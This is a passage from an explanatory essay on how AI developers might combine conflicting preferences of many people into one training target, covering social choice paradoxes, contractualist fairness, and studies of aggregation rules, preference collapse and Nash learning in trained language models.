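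Majority rule can let a majority harm a minority even when the majority has little to gain. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49%. Hurting them is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery would choose it too. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that barely cared, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

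Adding up utilities can give one person control. In the post's version, the AI rescales each person's utilities so that they all have the same variance across the options. Suppose Bob wants one option and considers all the others equally bad. With $N$ options, rescaling to a variance of 1 puts his favourite about $\sqrt{N}$ points above the rest. For somebody who likes half the options and dislikes the rest, the gap is 2 points. With a million options, Bob counts for as much as about 500 such people, and with $3 \times 10^{20}$ options he outweighs everyone alive. This problem depends on the method of rescaling. If everyone's scores ran from 0 to 10, Bob's largest gap would be 10, the same as anyone else's.

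The post also examines a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. In this version, a delegate for each person bargains as if chance will decide the vote. That protects small groups, because a majority can't be sure of winning, but it also rewards people who want to do harm. Suppose Bill, one of 100 people, wants everyone else to lose 1,000 points. Each of the others faces a 1% chance of that loss, or 10 points on average, and would give up almost 10 points to change his vote. If he wanted them to lose only 10 points, they would each give up at most a tenth of a point.

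One proposed repair allows only plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be with no AI. The post replies that, among billions of people, every possible action makes somebody worse off. Two people would be enough to rule out every plan, if one thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI and the other is a heretic who objects to punishment. This reply may be too pessimistic, because even the first person might accept an AI that was unable to punish anyone.

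The post concludes that everyone needs meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. It regards this safeguard as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and argues that no group target can include it. In its example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys doing so. Everybody else wants the AI to change him, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, which the safeguard would prevent.

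The example leaves out that many people dislike meddling with someone's character, which usually protects people like Dave. The post also claims that an individual has no reason to expect a group's AI to help them rather than hurt them. That seems too strong, since most people don't want to harm their neighbours. But Dave's protection would still depend on other people's views about autonomy, and he might reasonably want something firmer. One reader commented that developers are more likely to build systems that follow instructions, and the post's author replied that somebody could still build a group AI later.

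### Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity

Letting people control their own affairs can conflict with what everybody wants. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970, in a result called the liberal paradox. He kept two of Arrow's conditions, that the rule must work for any combination of rankings and that the group must prefer whatever everyone prefers. He added a third, that at least two people must each have a private matter, meaning a pair of options that the group ranks the way that person does. Any rule that meets all three conditions will sometimes produce a cycle, even if it gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

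Sen's example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

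Prude has the right to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, so the group prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it. Lewd has the right to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, so the group prefers Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If each person exercises their right, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

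Dave's case is simpler because he objects, so there is no unanimous wish to override. The LessWrong safeguard would limit what majorities can do to him. Sen's result implies that a strong version of the safeguard, giving people the final say over their private matters, would sometimes also have to override a wish that everyone shares. A weaker form of influence might avoid the conflict, but the post doesn't define "meaningful influence" precisely enough to tell.

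Philosophers have suggested several solutions. Allan Gibbard proposed that people could give up a right when using it would leave them worse off, so Prude and Lewd might make a deal. Robert Nozick thought rights should remove some options before the group chooses among the rest. Kazeev and Phan's floor works the same way. Sen pointed out that people who respect each other's rights may not want their own meddling preferences to count.

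### Filtering preferences before counting them

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but he excluded preferences based on malice, envy or sadism. He also wanted to count what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, instead of the preferences they state. Ronald Dworkin distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want for others, and argued that counting both can give some people's interests extra weight.

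A filter would help in obvious cases, but its results can depend on how its operator judges a single motive. Suppose four housemates want the assistant to announce when the fifth comes home late. Each of them would gain 3 points and the fifth would lose 10, so the announcement wins 12 to 10. If the operator decides that one of the four only wants to embarrass the fifth, the filter removes that person's 3 points and the announcement loses 9 to 10.

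Motives are also hard to classify. Bill may sincerely believe that other people deserve to suffer, so a filter for malice could miss his preference. Removing every preference about other people would exclude it, but would also exclude a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's wish for equality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give both as examples of preferences that other people and social norms help to form.

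Better information corrects some preferences, such as those of a housemate who doesn't know why another wants the recordings. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences also adapt to oppressive surroundings. Someone who has lived for years with a controlling partner may come to want the partner to check their messages, and learning more facts might not change that. Accepting this wish could help the controlling partner, but a developer who dismissed it would rely on a view about how people should live.

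### Disagreement about what is fair

People who disagree about recordings may also disagree about which standard is fair. The three who want instant deletion might call privacy a right, while the other two argue that a forgetful housemate has a fair claim to a day's storage. If the household votes on these principles, the losers can complain that the vote ignored how much they cared, just as they could after a vote on the rule itself. The household still has to combine conflicting views, now about principles, and developers face the same problem when they choose principles from public surveys.

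Contractualists, who judge principles by whether people could agree to them, reply that reasonable agreement is different from a vote. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject it. That depends on how each person's objection compares with other individuals' objections to the alternatives, not on how many people object. A crude way to apply this to the household is to find, for each option, the most that any one person would lose compared with getting their favourite.

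| | A: delete at once | B: keep for a day | C: keep for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, largest individual loss | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Set 2, largest individual loss | 3 | 9 | 10 |

Choosing the option that faces the weakest objection gives B in set 1 and A in set 2, whereas majority rule picks A both times. Maximising total welfare gives the same results as comparing objections here, but the two methods can differ in larger groups. If one person would lose 10 points under one rule and a thousand people would each lose 9 under another, comparing individual objections favours the second rule, because it spares the one person the larger loss. Some people see that as the main attraction of contractualism, and others see it as the main fault.

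The test also depends on people's reasons, which points don't capture. The others' enjoyment of Dave's discomfort gives him no reason to accept a rule, however much they enjoy it. Contractualism can therefore disregard spite without a separate filter, but somebody still has to judge which reasons are good and whose loss is greater. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether an agreement is fair whenever everybody gains relative to a fair starting point, or only if nobody can reasonably reject it.

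People can agree on a standard and still apply it differently, as they do with written constitutions. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial part of the data used for training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Annotators have to decide for themselves, and their unstated priorities become part of the target. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measured this discretion in two public datasets and warns that developers give annotators too much of it, with too little scrutiny.

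Developers could also try to predict what people would agree to. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a contractualist method centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI. But *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that Habermas distinguished between justifying a rule in solitary reasoning and justifying it to the people it affects, who can respond. A system can try to anticipate their objections, but the paper reports that language models don't yet represent people well enough on contested ethical questions.

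*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes holding AI systems accountable the way we hold public officials accountable. People often accept contested decisions by health officials because elected bodies oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. A household could likewise give a reason for its recording rule and let any member ask for a review. The members wouldn't have to agree on a theory of fairness first, but they would need a way to decide what happens when a review ends in disagreement.

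## What changes in a trained model when the target changes

A group's choice of target may make little difference to the model it gets. Only a few experiments have varied the target and measured the resulting models. Most use survey respondents or online communities, so their results apply more to towns and countries than to households.

### Keeping disagreement or removing it before training

Developers who regard disagreement as noise usually remove it before training by taking a majority vote. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how this affects a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical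 bias. Because the answers came from a model without safety filters, many were bad. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, then trained separate versions of seven models on each result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

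| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each answer | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as information rather than noise.

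The table doesn't settle whether the disagreement was more than noise, because averaging did about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging cancels out some random error, so we might see these results even if much of the disagreement was noise. It also reduces each answer to one number, which hides who disagreed with whom. Majority voting is also crude here, because three people using a five-point scale can easily pick three different points.

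The poor result for full agreement may be partly due to a lack of data. Raters differed on about 85% of answers, counting even a difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", so only about 260 were left to train on.

The rating scale also affected how much toxicity fell. The reduction shrank to 0.225 when the researchers merged the five points into three, and to 0.198 when they used only "agree" and "disagree". Training with the five-point scale therefore reduced toxicity about 22% more than training with the binary one. This fits the earlier point that a bare choice doesn't record how strong a preference is, although the binary version also had less data because it left out every neutral rating.

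### Whether a less toxic model suits the group better

Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by a similar amount, 0.046.

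So it matters whose ratings developers use. But GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all the models, and the groups never rated the models trained on their own views. Men had judged the original answers less toxic than women had, so a model trained on men's ratings might suit men very well and still get a worse score from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found 85% agreement between the scores and human experts, but those experts don't represent conservatives or women. A better test would ask each group to rate both models without knowing which was which.

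Members of each group also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A target based on "women's views" therefore still has to combine conflicting judgements.

The aggregation rule had a larger effect on toxicity than the choice between men's and women's ratings. Replacing majority votes with the full set of ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.084, more than twice the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings. The training algorithm had an even larger effect. When the researchers trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation reduced it by 0.020. Comparisons between two targets should therefore use the same training algorithm for both models.

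### When the candidate answers are too alike

People can reveal a difference in values only if the answers they compare differ in those values. Suppose somebody tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the developer can't learn from the comparisons that some users wanted a religious answer, whatever aggregation rule is used afterwards.

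Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing. The researchers hand-picked three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, which ran either from traditional to secular values or from economic and physical security to self-expression. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3.

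People in every country varied widely, but 21 language models answering the same requests in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. By a rough measure, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The measure counts a person as matched if they lean at least as far towards both values as the lowest-scoring model answers. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, the choices most favourable to existing models. The models are also a generation or more behind today's.

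The finding about sets of answers is more useful to developers. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and security values 30% of the time. A model that gave a traditional answer on 4% of its attempts would produce about the same 15% figure, since $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$.

Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking for all four answers at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security answer rose to 53%. If each independently sampled answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set would need more than 20 answers to reach 60%.

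The researchers then tested whether models could learn each of the four values from the two kinds of data. A GPT-4o-based judge picked the answer that better fitted a chosen value, and they trained Llama models on its picks. Models trained on independently written answers expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Those trained on the varied answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Answers from one model asked for variety also made better training data than independent answers from 21 different models.

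The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values, but not that the people who hold them would be happier. Pooled scores depend on which options are included, so adding more traditional answers may change the winner.

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can try several aggregation rules on the same votes. Two earlier datasets of this kind had only one annotator per prompt.

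### How well models know a particular community

Even if the data contain a community's views, a model may not be able to use them. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this with 12,149 examples from 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave 17 models a profile of each community and set four kinds of task.

| Task | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the comment the community likes most | 40% correct | DeepSeek-V3 |
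| Predict how support divides among the comments | 35% correct on the most popular one | Grok-4 |
| Identify the community from its votes | 84% correct | GPT-4o |
| Write a comment that fits the community | Highest rating from AI judges | DeepSeek-R1 |

With four comments to choose from on average, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so 40% is a modest success. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o mostly recognised the community from the subject and wording of the comments. When the researchers hid the votes, it kept 92% of its accuracy. All 17 models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

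The second task is meant to measure variation inside each community, which an average would hide. Reddit publishes only each comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimated the separate totals and treated each comment's share of the estimated upvotes as its share of support. Somebody who upvotes two comments counts twice, and a comment posted early has longer to collect votes. Lin and Wei also picked comments that ranged from popular to unpopular, so some of the spread comes from their selection. The result measures how votes were distributed, which may differ a good deal from how many members hold each view.

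The scoring also has a problem, because a model can get a low score by predicting an even split everywhere. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were closest to the estimated distributions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.113, where 0 means identical. Yet it identified the most popular comment only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If support divides 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, predicting 25% for every comment gives a divergence below 0.1 without using any information about the community.

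Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers, which is discouraging for towns and even more so for households. But models did better when they were given a community's actual conversations and not just a summary. A household assistant would have plenty of conversations to learn from, if the members let it use them.

Lin and Wei also trained a small model on the community data and tested it on a separate benchmark of individuals' survey answers. It predicted those answers better than a model given only each person's demographic details. Training on data about groups can evidently teach a model something about their members, though predicting a survey answer is very different from running a device that people share.

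### How a narrow majority becomes near-certain output

Once a model has learned what people prefer, stronger optimisation can erase the minority's share of its answers, as when a weak penalty turned a 60% majority for Y into 98% of the output. Researchers call this preference collapse. The trained model's probabilities follow

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, and $\beta$, the strength of optimisation, is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\lambda$.

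Even a small gap between the scores is enough. If 55% of people prefer Y to Z, Y's score is only about 0.2 higher. The table shows how often the trained model answers Y for three sizes of majority, if both answers were equally likely before training.

| $\beta$ | 51% prefer Y | 55% prefer Y | 60% prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
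| 20 | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |

At $\beta$ = 20, about 18 of every thousand users who ask the question will get Z, although 450 of them prefer it. These settings aren't extreme, since *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) describes the default setting for DPO as equivalent to $\beta$ = 10.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 would keep the proportions in this example, but the same $\beta$ applies to every question. If 95% of people reject an answer because it is rude or false, a model with $\beta$ = 1 still gives that answer 5% of the time. With $\beta$ = 10 it practically never does. Wu and Bodhwani point out that concentrated answers can be entirely appropriate when the reference population strongly agrees. But strong optimisation harms minorities where people disagree, and a developer with only one setting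 has to accept both effects.

In practice, candidate answers rarely start out equally likely. When Holliday and colleagues compared four answers to one prompt, the starting model gave one 96% of the probability and another 4%, leaving almost nothing for the other two. If Y starts at 1% and Z at 99%, and 55% of people prefer Y, the trained model answers Y only 7% of the time at $\beta$ = 10. With stronger optimisation, at $\beta$ = 50, it answers Y more than 99% of the time. The starting probabilities largely determine the result until optimisation is strong enough for the majority preference to override them. The model would answer Z 45% of the time, matching the minority's share, only by coincidence.

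Nearly certain behavior suits a device that needs one rule, but the household should know that training turns a 55 to 45 vote into a fixed policy.

### Averaging groups or protecting the worst-off

Few studies have trained models under different aggregation rules on the same data. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) did so in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, using international surveys and treated each country as a group. The model read a survey question and predicted how people would divide among the answers. Each group scored the prediction by how closely it matched that group's own opinions, and a server merged the scores into one reward.

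They compared the average score, the lowest score, the highest score and an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have fared badly so far. If $h_g$ is group $g$'s running average score, its weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

If two groups score 0.7 and 0.8, the first gets about 73% of the weight and the second 27%. Every group keeps some influence, whereas a strict worst-off rule, like the one in MaxMin-RLHF, uses only the lowest-scoring group at each step.

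*APPA* (2026), by the same researchers, extended the test to three small models and to demographic groups within the United States. The adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and gave a higher overall score than the worst-off rule in most configurations tested. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of rule changes a trained model, and that protecting the worst-off needn't lower everyone else's scores very much.

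But 28% is the best result, and no group members judged the outputs. The researchers used a separate model to predict each group's opinions, then used those predictions for both training and testing. Their fairness index measures only how similar the groups' scores are, so a model that served every group equally badly would get a perfect score.

Compromise may be easier in this task than in a home. A prediction can fall between two countries' opinions and be fairly close to both, while a home device can't both delete recordings at once and keep them for a day.

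### Pooled scores against the Nash method

Holliday and colleagues compared DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which approaches the maximal lottery. They applied both to 1,399 sets of rankings from OpenAI's CoVal data, each with four answers and about 17 voters, and took the starting probabilities from real language models. They looked for cases in which one voter's ranking moves the result in the wrong direction.

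| Unwanted effect | DPO | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| A voter moves an answer up, and its probability falls | Never | About 5% of sensitive cases with a weak penalty |
| A voter who ranks an answer first joins, and its probability falls, or the reverse for last place | 14–20% of sensitive cases at the default setting | Up to about 18% of sensitive cases |
| Training on two groups in a different order changes the result | Never | At least 18–21% of all cases with a weak penalty |

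A set of rankings is sensitive if one voter can shift an answer's probability by at least one percentage point. Depending on the settings, between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 sets were sensitive. In a household of five, one person is a fifth of the voters, so sensitive sets would probably be much more common.

In one DPO example, adding a voter who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability from 87% to 27%. This can happen because the voter also ranks the other answers, and those rankings can raise a rival's score by more than the first-place ranking raises the favourite's. People who rank answers honestly might therefore get a better result by not taking part.

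The order effect could matter in practice, because developers often train models in stages. Holliday and colleagues split the voters on one prompt into two groups and trained on them one after the other. NLHF chose an answer with near certainty in either order, but reversing the order changed which answer it chose. If a household's device learned from the parents one month and their grown-up children the next, the result might depend on who went first. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model removes the first of NLHF's faults in the table, but not the second or third.

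These figures come mainly from calculation, but the researchers also trained real models. DPO followed the theory very closely, and a practical version of NLHF usually did too, with some extreme exceptions. In some of these, voters strongly supported an answer that the starting model almost never wrote, and training instead raised the probability of a different answer that had been more likely from the start. Changing the training settings didn't fix this.

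Tests of average quality can miss such differences. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) left the language model unchanged and had it write 64 answers to each request. They then used a preference model's pairwise comparisons to compute the maximal lottery over the answers. On a summarising task, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the same rate as a version of the model trained with DPO. So two quite different rules can look equally good when a language model judges them on tasks where people mostly want the same thing.

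The average may also hide which users are worse off. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used maximal lotteries to choose among finished models and found that this method can favour models that do very badly for some groups of users. They propose instead choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result across plausible changes in the mix of preferences.

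### The missing household experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained models under several aggregation rules on the judgements of people who live together and asked those people to rate the results. The nearest work is on household assistants that use a single design. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) reports that people who tried its AgoraNest system were very satisfied with how it resolved conflicts and said it reduced quarrels at home. Satisfaction with one system can't show whether a majority vote or a welfare sum would have worked better.

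In workshops for the same project, many requests were about how much the assistant should do. One adult wanted a slider to set how much of the day it could plan before asking, and a child wanted hints with homework instead of answers. Each person could have their own setting, so these requests don't test an aggregation rule the way a shared recording device would.

If the target doesn't include a rule for settling disagreements, the trained model will still settle them in some way. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that training a model to serve one user at a time gives it no rule for settling conflicts between several. The model may favour whoever words a request most assertively, or whichever role appears most often in the conversation. Whether the recordings are kept or deleted might then depend on which of the five adults sounds most certain.
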